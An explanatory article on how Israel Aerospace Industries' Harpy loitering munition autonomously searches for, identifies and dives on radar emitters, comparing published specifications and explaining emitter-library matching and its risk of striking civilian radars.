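# How the Israel Aerospace Industries Harpy selects and attacks radar targets without an operator

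## What is Harpy, and how do we know how it works?

Harpy is a single-use armed drone that Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned Israeli aircraft and weapons company, builds to destroy radars. A crew launches it from a canister on a truck or ship. It flies to an area programmed before launch and circles there for hours, searching for radar signals. When a signal matches one in a stored list of hostile radars, Harpy dives on the source and explodes. Because no operator approves the attack, Harpy is a standard example in debates about autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated them.

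Manufacturers call this kind of weapon a loitering munition because it loiters over an area until a target appears. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as Harpy's users. The United States may also become a user. In June 2026 the American company Palladyne AI agreed to manufacture and market Harpy and two related weapons for the US military, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Aerospace Industries, Palladyne AI to team up to sell Harpy, Harop*.

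### How a radar gives itself away

A radar finds aircraft by sending out pulses of radio energy and detecting the small part that bounces back. The delay gives the aircraft's distance, and the direction of the antenna gives its bearing. Anyone else in the path of the pulses can also detect them with a suitable receiver, so a radar reveals its presence and direction when it transmits.

A good receiver can usually detect a radar from well beyond the distance at which the radar can detect the aircraft carrying the receiver. Radio energy spreads out as it travels, so the power reaching the receiver falls with the square of the distance (1/R²). The radar depends on an echo, which spreads out again on the way back, so the power it receives falls with the fourth power of the distance (1/R⁴). Doubling the distance cuts the power at the receiver to a quarter and the power of the radar's echo to a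 sixteenth. Antennas and electronics also affect detection range. A small drone also reflects very little energy. *Harpy Israeli Loitering Munition Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)*, an entry in ARMSNET's online equipment database, puts Harpy's radar cross-section, a measure of how much energy it reflects, below half a square metre.

Harpy carries a passive radar receiver, called the seeker, in its nose. The seeker detects radar signals and steers towards them but transmits nothing itself. If the radar's crew stops transmitting, the seeker has nothing to steer by.

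Radars are worth attacking because air defences depend on them. A surface-to-air missile battery needs radar to find aircraft and, in many designs, to guide its missiles. Air forces therefore try to disable the radars before they send in bombers, a task called suppression of enemy air defences. They can destroy a radar or frighten its crew into leaving it off, though the second method works only while the radar stays off.

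### Why anyone wanted a weapon that waits

The established weapon for this job is the anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar transmissions. Its speed leaves the radar crew little time to react. However, it stays in the air for minutes at most, and a crew that keeps its radar off for that long has a fair chance of surviving. Someone also usually has to fly an aircraft close enough to fire it.

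IAI built Harpy to attack radars whose locations the attacker does not know. In Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems*, a company official says that IAI already had autonomous missiles when the work began, but that operators were often unsure where their targets were. IAI's advertisement on Naval News, *Loitering Munitions*, adds that Harpy was meant to replace combat aircraft in a very dangerous mission. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), the fullest public description of the weapon, also says that users can launch a loitering munition into a "killbox" without knowing what is in it.

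Because Harpy can circle for hours, switching off a radar for ten minutes no longer helps its crew. They must either stay off the air for most of a day, in which case the radar has been suppressed, or transmit and risk an attack. The tradeoff for the attacker is that Harpy is a slow, propeller-driven aircraft, and the people who launch it may not know which radar it will strike, or whether it will strike one at all.

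### Where Harpy came from

Most accounts of Harpy start with Israel's campaign in Lebanon in 1982. Israeli drones had already recorded the frequencies of Syrian radars there, and the Israelis had programmed those frequencies into anti-radiation missiles. On 9 June, according to The War Zone's *Meet Israel’s ‘Suicide Squad’ of Self-Sacrificing Drones*, decoy drones led the Syrian crews to switch on their radars, and fighters then attacked the radars and missile sites. Israel destroyed 17 of 19 sites within hours. Israeli manufacturers afterwards looked for a way to make one machine that could provoke, locate and attack radars. The War Zone names no designer or document for that last step, so the link between the 1982 campaign and Harpy is plausible but not documented.

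IAI developed Harpy during the 1980s and first tested it in 1989. Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016) has it entering service in the early 1990s. IAI's current brochure, *HARPY* (2025), advertises "over 40 Years" of operational experience, which would mean Harpy was in the field by 1985, before its first test. Perhaps the number counts all of IAI's work on drones.

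Sources also disagree about who designed Harpy. In one account, the South African arms company Kentron sold IAI the designs of its ARD-10 drone in the late 1980s. Another, in METIS's conflict database entry *Harpy*, traces the weapon to an anti-radar drone by the German firm Dornier. The blogger Bayou Renaissance Man (2026) accepts both accounts and quotes a history in which the Germans sold their design details after the Soviet Union had collapsed. That sale would have come too late, because Harpy flew in 1989. According to the same history, the German project failed partly because it lacked a workable seeker, so even if the sale took place, the part of Harpy that finds targets did not come from Dornier. Israel has called Harpy an indigenous design.

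### Four weapons with similar names

The original Harpy and Harpy NG (for "New Generation") are both radar-homing weapons. IAI showed the NG at the Singapore Airshow in February 2016, with a seeker that covers much lower frequencies and a new airframe, taken from the separate Harop weapon, that lets it fly longer and higher. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) describes a munition with a camera in place of the radar seeker and a human operator who supervises the attack. Mini Harpy is a much smaller, electrically powered 50 kg munition with both a camera and a radar seeker. IAI offers it with operator control or, as an option, fully autonomous operation.

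IAI gives no performance figures for Harpy on its current product page or in the brochure. The published figures come from other sources, including *The missile that looks like a UAV* from the Israeli news site Ynetnews, and they are inconsistent.

| | Original Harpy | Harpy NG |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 114 kg (Watts and Bode; ARMSNET) | 160 kg (Ynetnews) |
| Warhead | 15 kg (Defense Update); 18 kg (ARMSNET); 32 kg (The War Zone) | 15 kg (Defense Update; Ynetnews) |
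| Range | 200 km (Watts and Bode); 500 km (ARMSNET) | "Extended", no figure (IAI) |
| Endurance | 9 hours (Watts and Bode; ARMSNET) | About 6 hours (Defense Update); about 9 hours (Ynetnews) |
| Speed | 417 km/h maximum (ARMSNET) | 120 km/h average (Ynetnews) |
| Frequency coverage | 2–18 GHz (secondary references) | 0.8–18 GHz (secondary references); "much lower frequencies" than before (IAI) |

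Some of the conflicts have likely explanations. A 23 kg warhead is also reported, but that figure seems to belong to Harop. The War Zone gives Harop a 50-pound (23 kg) charge, though The Aviationist gives it 15 kg. The 32 kg figure for Harpy comes from a line in The War Zone that reads "70-hp", which must be a mistake for 70 pounds. For the original Harpy, 15 kg seems the safest figure because Defense Update reports that the NG kept its predecessor's warhead.

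The two ranges probably measure different things. ARMSNET lists 500 km as Harpy's flight range and 200 km as its communications range, and The Aviationist likewise gives 200 km as the range of Harop's data link. The War Zone puts Harop's range at about 600 miles, roughly double Harpy's, which would put Harpy's near 480 km. It is less clear why a weapon that needs no operator would have a communications range. Watts and Bode mention a data link for remote target designation among Harpy's later upgrades, but do not establish which customers have it.

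The nine-hour endurance that two sources give for plain "Harpy" may be the NG's. Ynetnews reports that the NG's nine hours were a 40 per cent improvement, which implies about six and a half hours for the original. ARMSNET's entry seems to mix the two versions, because it lists the original's weight with the ceiling and endurance that Ynetnews gives for the NG.

### How good is the evidence?

Nearly all public knowledge of Harpy comes, directly or indirectly, from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), the company that sells it. IAI calls the weapon "fully autonomous" in its October 2025 brochure and on its product page, and the brochure adds that it "searches, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys" enemy radars. IAI does not explain in either place how Harpy identifies a radar or exactly what "fully autonomous" covers. An earlier version of the product page gave more detail, and Watts and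 Bode preserve some of it, including the feature that breaks off an attack when the target shuts down. *HARPY*, the sales page of IAI's American partner Palladyne AI, adds only that the weapon can "locate and identify frequencies".

Stefano D'Urso describes the most important step, comparing a received signal with a stored list, in The Aviationist. He thanks IAI for help with the article and mentions taking care not to reveal sensitive information, so the account is well informed but also one that the manufacturer was content to see published. Watts and Bode describe a search for prespecified radio frequencies, but their footnote cites the same article. There is good reason to believe that Harpy uses a stored list, because the claim comes from people with access to the company and because no simpler method would let the weapon tell one radar from another. However, the public evidence is close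 to a single source. What the list contains and how closely a signal must match it remain unknown.

Watts and Bode have neither used these weapons nor watched anyone test them. They call their entries "indicative" and cannot tell whether armed forces have fielded every feature in the brochures. Boulanin and Verbruggen, at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, provide a more independent check in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), which draws on published literature and background interviews. They concluded that loitering weapons were the only offensive type known to acquire and engage targets autonomously, with people setting the area, the loitering time and the category of target in advance. This supports the outline of how Harpy works, though not the details of its seeker.

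IAI is not always consistent, even about simple facts. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) lists Mini Harpy's endurance as one hour, the product page lists at least 80 minutes, and IAI's Naval News advertisement lists about an hour and a half, so any single figure may be unreliable.

Press coverage also contains errors, most of which come from confusing Harpy with Harop. The two most notable are that Harpy carries a camera and that it can fly home if it finds no target. The War Zone describes both abilities in a passage about Harop but writes "Harpy" once in the middle of it, so a hurried reader could easily attribute them to Harpy. Watts and Bode list a radio-frequency seeker as Harpy's only sensor, and The Aviationist reports that IAI designed neither weapon for recovery; only test prototypes had landing gear. Gettinger and Holland Michel's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) lists "Harpy/Harop" as a single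 platform, which obscures the fact that Harop has an operator in the attack and Harpy does not. Airport Technology also dates the NG's first appearance to 2022, six years after AIN's *New Loitering Munitions Feature in Growing IAI Portfolio* (2016) covered its unveiling.

A web page titled *Harpy NG* makes the unsupported claim that the new seeker uses artificial intelligence to distinguish civilian weather radars from military ones. This ability would matter a great deal if it were real, but IAI doesn't mention it in its 2016 announcement, its current brochure or its product page, and the company would have every reason to advertise it.

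## What happens between programming and impact?

Before launch, a crew in the battery's ground control centre plans the Harpy's flight and programs the munitions. The most detailed public account of the later steps is Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, which dates from about 2006 and covers the original Harpy. Defense Update does not name its sources, but its account matches The Aviationist's on the main steps.

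### Planning and testing

The crew can plan a standalone mission or fit it around the flights of other crewed or uncrewed aircraft. They then program each munition separately. The program includes waypoints that the munition must fly through to reach the search area.

Someone must also load the emitter library. Defense Update describes Harpy prioritising threats, so it must also be given some rule for ranking targets. Public sources do not reveal who loads the library and the rule, or whether a crew in the field can edit them. The NG seems to offer more choice at this stage, since Ynetnews reports that its operator can load several attack scenarios, including what the munition should do if its main target is missing.

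Until launch, Harpy stays in a sealed container that doubles as its launcher. The crew can fuel and drain it there, and it runs built-in tests at intervals. Just before launch, the crew also tests the seeker with a radar simulator, a device that imitates radar signals. Passing this test shows that the seeker works but not that the emitter library is correct, because a working seeker would respond just as well to an entry that describes the wrong radar.

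### Launch and search

A rocket booster pushes Harpy out of its canister. The wings then unfold, and a piston engine with a two-blade propeller at the back takes over. The Aviationist puts the top speed at 225 knots (417 km/h) and the maximum altitude at 15,000 feet (4,572 m). *Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (Gettinger, 2023) lists nearly identical figures, so both accounts probably come from the same source.

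Harpy flies between its waypoints without anyone steering it. IAI's American partner Palladyne AI advertises that Harpy can operate where satellite navigation is unavailable, so it must have another way of tracking its position. It probably uses inertial navigation, which measures an aircraft's accelerations to calculate how far it has moved, though neither company describes the system. Accuracy matters because a munition that drifts 5 km off course will search an area 5 km from the one its crew chose.

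Once it arrives, Harpy circles while its seeker searches both along the flight track and across it, so it can detect a radar without pointing its nose at it. According to IAI's advertisement on Naval News, Harpy can fly at high or low altitude, even below the clouds. Flying higher lets the seeker detect more distant radars, because radar signals travel in nearly straight lines and the curve of the earth blocks them. For an antenna on flat ground, the limit is roughly 90 km from 500 m up and 280 km from 15,000 feet. But *Performance analysis and design of loitering munitions* (Voskuijl, 2021) shows that propeller aircraft of this kind stay up longer when they fly low.

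At high altitude, the seeker could detect radars far outside the search area. It is unclear whether the search area limits where Harpy may attack or only where it circles. Defense Update says Harpy will attack any hostile radar activated "in its vicinity", and Flight Daily News uses nearly the same words, but neither defines the vicinity. IAI could have programmed Harpy to reject signals from beyond a boundary, but it does not advertise such a limit. Adding one would take extra work, because a passive receiver measures the direction of a signal much more easily than the distance to its source.

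### How long can it stay there?

Sources disagree on the original Harpy's endurance. Voskuijl lists 2 hours for the original and 9 for the Harpy NG. StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2005) gives the original 6 hours, and Ynetnews's comparison with the NG implies 6.5. Secondary references often quote about 2.5 hours, along with a speed of 185 km/h.

At 185 km/h, Harpy would take 500 ÷ 185 = 2.7 hours to fly its reported range of 500 km. That is close to the 2.5-hour endurance figure, so both figures may describe how far Harpy can fly on one load of fuel. If so, a Harpy sent to an area 500 km away would have no time left to search, and might run out of fuel before it arrived. With StrategyPage's six hours, it would have a little over three hours to search.

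Because Harpy does not return, its search time is roughly its endurance minus the time spent flying out. The table gives this for a search area 200 km from the launcher, the range that Watts and Bode list.

| Version and endurance | Assumed speed | Total distance flown | Time left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2 hours (Voskuijl) | 185 km/h | 370 km | 55 minutes |
| Original, 2.5 hours (secondary references) | 185 km/h | about 460 km | 1 hour 25 minutes |
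| Original, 6 hours (StrategyPage) | 185 km/h | 1,110 km | 4 hours 55 minutes |
| NG, 9 hours (Ynetnews) | 120 km/h | 1,080 km | 7 hours 20 minutes |

These numbers are rough because Harpy probably flies more slowly when circling than in transit, and it may need some fuel at the end to reach the place where it destroys itself.

If the original Harpy could search for only 55 minutes, a radar crew could outlast it by staying off the air for an hour, and the attacker would have to keep sending more. About six hours seems more plausible, because Defense Update describes a mission of "several hours over the target area". But Voskuijl's two hours could be right for an early production version.

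Part of the NG's improvement probably comes from the airframe it shares with Harop, whose wing tips unfold after launch. Voskuijl finds that long, slender wings, low weight, an efficient engine and a low flying speed are best for endurance.

### The dive

When a signal matches an entry in the emitter library, Harpy stops circling and dives almost vertically. It steers to keep the source of the signal ahead of it, which in principle it can do without knowing the radar's coordinates.

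Harpy detonates its warhead just above the target, which Defense Update says does the most damage to the antenna and surrounding facilities. Antennas are large and exposed, so fragments from an explosion overhead can wreck one without a direct hit. Public accounts do not specify the type of fuze that sets off the warhead at the right height.

IAI's Harpy brochure lists a "vertical angle of strike capability", but Palladyne AI describes strikes from any direction with "shallow or steep dive profiles". Palladyne's wording is very close to a sentence in IAI's Harop brochure, so Palladyne may have taken it from a description of the wrong weapon. Alternatively, Harpy may be able to do both, and IAI may prefer to advertise the vertical dive.

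The Aviationist reports that IAI prefers it because most air-defence systems have a blind spot directly above them. A search radar has to find aircraft while they are still far away, when they appear low in the sky. An aircraft at an altitude of 10 km and 100 km away is only about six degrees above the horizon. Designers therefore concentrate the radar's energy at low angles and send less of it higher up. The antenna usually turns around a vertical axis, so it covers every compass direction but never points straight up.

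The result is a cone of poor coverage that widens with height. At 15,000 feet, its radius is about 4.6 km if the beam reaches 45 degrees above the horizon, and about 1.7 km if it reaches 70 degrees. Many launchers also have trouble hitting something directly overhead, because a missile needs time and distance to turn towards its target.

The blind spot only helps Harpy at the end of its flight. Before that, it must cross the area that the radar covers well, where it depends on its small size to avoid detection. A second radar a few kilometres away can also watch the space above the first. The seeker may have less signal to home on during the dive, since the radar sends little energy upwards. Presumably the signal is still strong enough, because the seeker receives it directly and gets closer to the source throughout the dive.

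At a constant 225 knots, or about 116 metres per second, a fall from 15,000 feet would take around 40 seconds, and a fall from 1,000 metres less than nine. These times are only illustrative, because no public source gives Harpy's real dive speed. The 225 knots is a general top speed, and Harpy would enter the dive from a slower cruise.

Voskuijl sets out what determines the speed of a steady dive. The engine's useful power and the power that gravity supplies must together equal the power lost to drag. Leaving out the drag that comes from producing lift, which disappears when an aircraft points straight down, the balance is:

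ηP + WV sin γ = ½ρV³SC

P is the engine's power, η is the propeller's efficiency, W is the aircraft's weight, V is its speed and γ is the angle of the dive below the horizontal. The density of the air is ρ, S is the wing area and C measures how much drag the aircraft's shape causes. Gravity contributes nothing in level flight, where sin γ is zero, but sin γ rises to one in a vertical dive, so a heavier munition falls faster. If 225 knots is Harpy's top speed in level flight, it could dive faster than that, and the 40 seconds would be too long. Calculating the error would require drag and propeller data that IAI has not published.

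### If the radar shuts down

The radar crew may be able to save themselves during the dive by switching off the radar. If the signal stops, Harpy aborts the dive and goes back to searching. Defense Update writes that it "can" abort, while The Aviationist describes the abort as automatic. IAI's earlier product page listed this feature. The current one does not, probably because the page is so short, and nothing suggests that IAI has removed the feature from the weapon.

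Harpy cannot treat every gap in a signal as a shutdown. Many radars rotate, so the strongest part of the beam points towards the munition for only a fraction of each turn. The seeker may pick up weaker energy the rest of the time, but Harpy still needs a rule for how long a gap must last before it aborts. IAI has not published that rule, and without it we cannot tell how quickly a crew must switch off the radar to make Harpy abort.

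There must also be a height below which Harpy can no longer pull out of its dive. Suppose it is diving straight down at 225 knots and can pull up at four times the force of gravity, the load Voskuijl calculates for a tight turn by a lighter drone, the Samad-2. It would lose about 390 metres before levelling off. If the crew switched off its radar when Harpy was lower than that, Harpy could not abort the attack. It might still miss, since it would have no signal to steer by, but it would land nearby.

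After an abort, Harpy keeps circling and can attack the radar if its crew start transmitting again. It is not known whether Harpy stores the position of a radar that has gone silent and prioritizes that radar afterwards. The makers of Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, which closely resembles Harpy, claim something similar. According to Watts and Bode, officials there say it can fly on for more than 500 km in case a lost radar comes back on.

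### If no target appears

Defense Update reports that the crew programs the original Harpy to self-destruct over a designated area if it finds no target. Ynetnews reports that if the Harpy NG does not find its primary target, it can explode on a secondary target or crash in a predetermined area. Watts and Bode list the same two options, but they cite Ynetnews, so they are not an independent source.

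Ynetnews does not explain what a secondary target is. It could be another, lower-priority kind of radar, in which case the NG would still need a signal before it could attack. It could also be a fixed location that the crew entered before launch, which the NG would strike whether or not anything there was transmitting. The first reading seems more likely because the second would make the NG a rather different weapon from the one IAI advertises, but Ynetnews's wording allows either.

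It is also unclear whether the NG's warhead explodes when the munition crashes. Both versions leave falling wreckage, so the crew need to choose a place where it is unlikely to hurt anyone. They or the designers must also set when the search ends, so that Harpy has enough fuel left to reach that place. None of the accounts covers what happens if the engine or navigation fails before Harpy gets there.

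### How several Harpys share an area

IAI intended Harpy to be used in large numbers. Defense Update describes a battery of three trucks with 18 launchers each, or 54 munitions, plus a ground control station and a support unit. Ynetnews describes a Harpy NG battery of three launchers with 12 munitions each, or 36. The NG weighs 160 kg, compared with the 135 kg Defense Update gives for the original, and has a larger airframe, which may be why each truck carries fewer munitions.

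A battery can launch its munitions all at once, for example just before an air raid, or stagger them to keep an area under threat for longer. Based on the figures in the table, an NG battery could keep 12 munitions over an area 200 km away for about 22 hours by launching in three groups.

Defense Update says that each munition operates autonomously, without interfering with the others or overlapping them, but does not explain how. The simplest method would be to give each one its own part of the search area, and perhaps its own altitude, during programming. That would keep the munitions apart in the air, but two seekers in neighbouring areas could still detect the same radar. Both might then dive on it, since no source describes Harpys exchanging information.

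The abort feature could limit the waste. If the first munition destroyed the radar, the signal would stop, and the second could return to its search if it were still high enough. An attacker might be happy to have two munitions on the way anyway, since air defences could shoot one down.

### Can anyone call it back?

In the early 2000s IAI worked on a Harpy with a datalink, a radio link for communicating with the munition in flight. Flight International, an aviation weekly, reported that ground forces would use the link to allocate targets. IAI's idea was to launch a "squadron" of Harpys that would circle as usual but receive continuous updates on potential targets. A ground station or an aircraft would set the order of attack. This version would carry a camera alongside the radar seeker.

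It is doubtful that any customer received the datalink. Flight International once reported that China had signed a $100 million deal for the latest Harpy, with a datalink for assigning it to a specific emitter. But in January 2005 the magazine wrote that the current Harpy relied on its own sensor to attack, and that an improved version "will have" a datalink. According to this account, China had bought its Harpys in 1994 and contracted with IAI in 2003 to upgrade them. A follow-up report said the upgrade was meant to add the datalink, but the United States objected and got the work halted.

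According to another Flight International report, the datalink and the camera were for a new munition that IAI was developing in parallel with the Harpy upgrade. That munition closely resembles Harop, which has a camera and a two-way link, so the work may have ended up there. Watts and Bode also mention the datalink upgrade, but they rely on two of these same Flight International reports, so their account is not independent evidence.

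Operators might not have been able to recall even a Harpy with this datalink. Flight International describes people using the link to assign targets and set priorities, but does not mention cancelling an attack. Since the link could carry a new target, it could presumably also carry an order to stop, but IAI would have had to design the munition to obey one.

No source describes a way to recall a Harpy or call off its attack after launch, and IAI markets it as "fire and forget". IAI would have good reason to mention such control if Harpy had it, because the company advertises it for other munitions. Its Harop brochure states that the weapon "may be aborted if required", and The Aviationist reports that Mini Harpy's operator can stop an attack at any stage, even when the munition is using its radar seeker.

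There is weak evidence that the NG may have some kind of communications link, perhaps for reporting its position. Voskuijl's database, like ARMSNET's, includes a communications range of 200 km, but lists it only for the NG and has no entry for the original. The figure could be in the wrong column. The crew's last chance to stop a Harpy is before they launch it, unless a customer's version has a link that IAI does not advertise.

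## How does Harpy decide that a signal comes from a target?

After launch, Harpy chooses what to attack by comparing the signals it receives with a preloaded emitter library. In Defense Update's two-sentence account, when the seeker picks up a "suspicious" radar, Harpy compares the signal with a library of hostile emitters, prioritises the threat, and attacks if "the target is verified". The Aviationist similarly describes Harpy comparing the radar's "signature" with a database of known air defence systems, then diving once it has confirmed the target.

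These descriptions differ slightly. A list of hostile emitters would contain only radars that someone has judged to be the enemy's, while a list of known air defence systems could include models that friendly or neutral countries also use. Both descriptions probably refer to the same list, but this isn't clear from the wording.

Neither account explains what verification involves or describes Harpy repeating the comparison during the dive. Harpy might measure the signal several times before it attacks, or "verified" might only mean that it found a match. IAI advertises a seeker with "wide RF coverage" (a broad range of radio frequencies). It does not publish which features of a signal the seeker measures or how far a signal may differ from a library entry and still match.

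Textbooks and open research explain how radar recognition generally works. Harpy probably follows similar steps, because a passive receiver can measure only a few properties of a pulse.

### Sorting the pulses

A receiver above a busy area detects pulses from many radars, mixed together in the order they arrive. It can typically measure each pulse's time of arrival, frequency, length, direction and strength, but not the distance to the radar that sent it. *The Turing Synthetic Radar Dataset* (Gunn, Hosford and colleagues, 2026) uses these five measurements to simulate what a receiver would record in crowded conditions.

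Two other useful features appear only across a series of pulses. The pulse interval is the time between one pulse and the next from the same radar. The scan pattern shows how the antenna moves. As a rotating antenna's beam sweeps past the receiver, the pulses get stronger and then weaker, and the time between peaks is the time the antenna takes to turn once. To measure either feature, the receiver must first work out which pulses came from the same radar, a step engineers call deinterleaving.

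Suppose one radar transmits a pulse every 1,000 microseconds (µs) and another every 700 µs, and a receiver detects pulses at 0, 150, 850, 1,000, 1,550, 2,000, 2,250, 2,950 and 3,000 µs. The gaps between neighbouring pulses look irregular: 150, 700, 150, 550, 450, 250, 700 and 50 µs. But a computer that compares every pulse with every later one finds a gap of 700 µs four times and a gap of 1,000 µs three times. Multiples such as 1,400 µs also recur, so the computer needs a rule for discounting them before it can assign each pulse to one of the two radars.

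This method works well for radars with steady intervals. It does much worse when a radar varies its intervals in complicated ways or when the receiver misses many pulses, according to *The Intelligent Evolution of Radar Signal Deinterleaving* (2025), a review of the field. Later methods therefore also group pulses by frequency, length and direction. Direction easily separates a radar to the north from one to the east, but it does little to separate two radars at the same distant airfield.

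The dataset by Gunn and colleagues gives some idea of the difficulty. It contains 6,000 simulated recordings, with 68 types of transmitter and up to 110 emitters per recording. Half the recordings imitate a receiver that covers all frequencies at once, and these contain about 959,000 pulses on average. The other half imitate a receiver that steps through narrow bands and misses everything outside the current one, and these contain about 30,000. IAI does not reveal which kind of receiver Harpy carries, but a stepping receiver could miss a radar whose beam swept past while the receiver was tuned to another band.

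In *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings*, Agnihotri and Kaur (2026) tested a neural network on part of this dataset. They divided the recordings into windows of 256 pulses, with an average of about nine active emitters per window. The best version scored 0.58 on a scale where 1 means perfect sorting. The test is hard because 256 pulses is a short sample, and a munition that circles for hours can collect far more. Military equipment may also perform better than any published method. But sorting errors matter, because a pulse interval calculated from a mix of two radars' pulses may match neither radar.

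### Comparing a signal with the library

Once the receiver has isolated one radar's pulses, the simplest way to recognise the radar is to compare the pulses' measured features with stored ranges of values. The table shows one library entry and three signals. The numbers are invented, and real entries may contain more features.

| Feature | Library entry | Hostile radar | Ship's radar | Civilian weather radar |
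|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 5,400–5,600 MHz | 5,480 MHz | 5,520 MHz | 5,560 MHz |
| Pulse length | 0.8–1.2 µs | 1.0 µs | 0.3 µs | 0.9 µs |
| Pulse interval | 950–1,050 µs | 1,010 µs | 400 µs | 980 µs |
| Time per rotation | 5.5–6.5 s | 6.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.2 s |
| Result | | Match | No match | Match |

The ship's radar matches on frequency but not on the other three features, so a munition that checks all four would ignore it, but one that checked only frequency would attack it. The weather radar falls within every range, so the munition would attack this civilian target even though the comparison worked as designed.

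Ranking the threats would not necessarily prevent this. If Harpy ranks targets by type, the hostile radar and the weather radar would get the same priority, because both match the same entry.

Unrelated radars can have similar signals because their designers face the same physical limits. For example, a simple pulsed radar usually has to wait for the echo from its most distant target before it transmits again. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 km per second and must go out and back, so the greatest distance it can measure without confusion is:

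R = cT/2

A radar's maximum unambiguous range is cT/2, where c is the speed of light and T is the pulse interval. An interval of 1,000 µs gives 150 km. Two engineers who each want a range of about 150 km may therefore choose similar intervals, even if one radar is for detecting bombers and the other for detecting rain. Engineers make similar compromises when choosing frequency and rotation speed.

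Modern multifunction radars don't fit this kind of library because they perform several tasks at once and change their signals to suit each one. The German research organisation Fraunhofer concluded in slides from 2020 that the traditional database format is "not suited" to such radars and that recognising them requires new methods. A library could list many separate modes for one radar or give it very wide ranges, but wide ranges would also match other radars.

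### How close must a match be?

Even a simple radar never produces exactly the same measurements twice. Its components drift, individual units of the same model differ, and noise affects the receiver. A library entry therefore has to allow some tolerance around the expected value.

Suppose that measurements of a hostile radar's pulse interval average 1,000 µs, that those of a different type of radar average 1,060 µs, and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 20 µs. With these invented figures, the choice of tolerance has the following effect.

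| Tolerance around 1,000 µs | Hostile radars missed | Other radars accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ±20 µs | 32% | 2% |
| ±35 µs | 8% | 11% |
| ±50 µs | 1% | 31% |
| ±60 µs | 0.3% | 50% |

No setting removes both errors, because the two radars' measurements overlap. An attacker who fears losing aircraft to a missed radar has a reason to choose wide tolerances, which make Harpy more likely to attack something else.

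Checking more features helps prevent false matches if the other radar differs in several of them. Suppose the library entry has four features, the measurements vary independently, and the other radar differs as much in each feature as it does in pulse interval. With a ±50 µs tolerance for pulse interval and equivalent tolerances for the other features, the other radar would pass all four tests less than 1% of the time (0.31⁴ ≈ 0.009). The hostile radar would fail at least one test about 5% of the time, up from 1%. But if the other radar differed only in pulse interval, it would still match about 30% of the time.

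The same tradeoff appears in more complex systems. Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, trained neural networks to classify simulated radar pulses and allowed them to leave a pulse unclassified when their uncertainty was too high. The remaining classifications were more reliable, but there were fewer of them. The benefit was largest when the signals were very weak. When the noise was 100 times as powerful as the signal, leaving out the most uncertain pulses improved accuracy on the rest by up to 46%.

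A munition could follow a similar rule and keep circling whenever a match was doubtful, but it would then miss some chances to attack hostile radars. Neither IAI nor the press accounts reveal whether Harpy has such a rule.

### A match identifies a type of radar

Even a correct match shows only that the signal fits a type of radar. Manufacturers sell the same model to several countries, and armies capture equipment from each other. A signal from a radar that one country uses to guide missiles may look just like the signal from the same model in a neutral country.

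Radar pulses do not normally contain the owner's name, so someone has to infer the owner from other information. The aircraft transponders that Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied in *A Detection Method of Novel Class for Radiation Source Individuals* are different because they broadcast an address that identifies each aircraft, along with flight data such as its position.

Human analysts also rely on that other information to identify radars. Zuo, Ren and Li (2026), in *A Masked Representation Alignment-Based Self-Supervised Learning Method for Radar Emitter Recognition*, used three sets of signals that satellites had recorded from ships and land-based radars. At least two experienced analysts labelled each signal using its frequency, pulse length and pulse interval, along with records of which ships or other platforms carried each radar and where armed forces had deployed it. The researchers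 left out any signal that the analysts could not identify confidently.

Zuo and colleagues then trained a neural network to recognise the types from frequency, pulse length and pulse interval alone. It was right more than 98% of the time on one set of 13 shipborne types, 95.5% on 14 land-based types and 86.7% on another set of 11 shipborne types. It reached 99.3% on simulated signals. These are good results for three measurements, but the signals were ones the analysts had already found identifiable, and every type was in the training data. The tests also didn't measure whether the network could tell who was using the radar.

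Some researchers try to recognise individual transmitters instead. Small manufacturing differences leave traces in a transmitter's signal, like a fingerprint. In principle, a munition could use them to distinguish one army's radar from another army's identical model, if someone had already recorded that particular radar. But the traces are subtle and may change with conditions. In *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) recorded 12 transmitters over two days, altering their temperature for one session, so that other researchers could look for methods that still work despite such changes. Public descriptions of Harpy's library mention hostile emitters and known air defence systems, but not fingerprints of individual radars.

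A radar signal also does not show what its owner is using the radar for at that moment. The same surveillance radar might be used to direct fighters, help airliners land, or both. The signal contains no information about a hospital next door or a maintenance crew working under the antenna.

A camera, such as the one on IAI's Mini Harpy, could help with some of this. It may show that a radar is next to a school, though it may not show who owns it. Harpy has only its radar seeker, so its designers and users must deal with these questions before launch.

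### Where is the signal coming from?

A single passive bearing gives the direction a signal came from but not the distance it travelled, so the source could be anywhere along that line. A radar can measure distance by timing its own echoes, but a passive receiver has no record of when the pulse was sent.

Signal strength isn't enough to identify a target either. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so a radar 100 km away looks as strong as one 50 km away if it transmits four times as much power in the receiver's direction. The strength also changes as the radar's antenna turns.

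A moving aircraft can estimate its distance from a radar by taking bearings from different places and finding where the lines cross. If it flies 10 km at right angles to its first bearing, the direction of a radar 50 km away changes by about 11 degrees, while that of a radar 200 km away changes by only about 3 degrees. If each bearing could be wrong by a degree or two, the aircraft could roughly locate the nearer radar but would have a very poor estimate of the distance to the farther one. Harpy would need about three minutes to fly those 10 km at 185 km/h, and the radar would have to transmit at the start and end of that flight.

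A radar's distance matters because Harpy may receive signals from far outside its search area. From 15,000 feet, its radio horizon is about 280 km away. A circle of that radius covers about 246,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of the United Kingdom. A circular search area with a radius of 20 km would be about half of one per cent of that. Hills would block some signals and others would be too weak to detect, but Harpy would be most likely to pick up powerful long-range radars.

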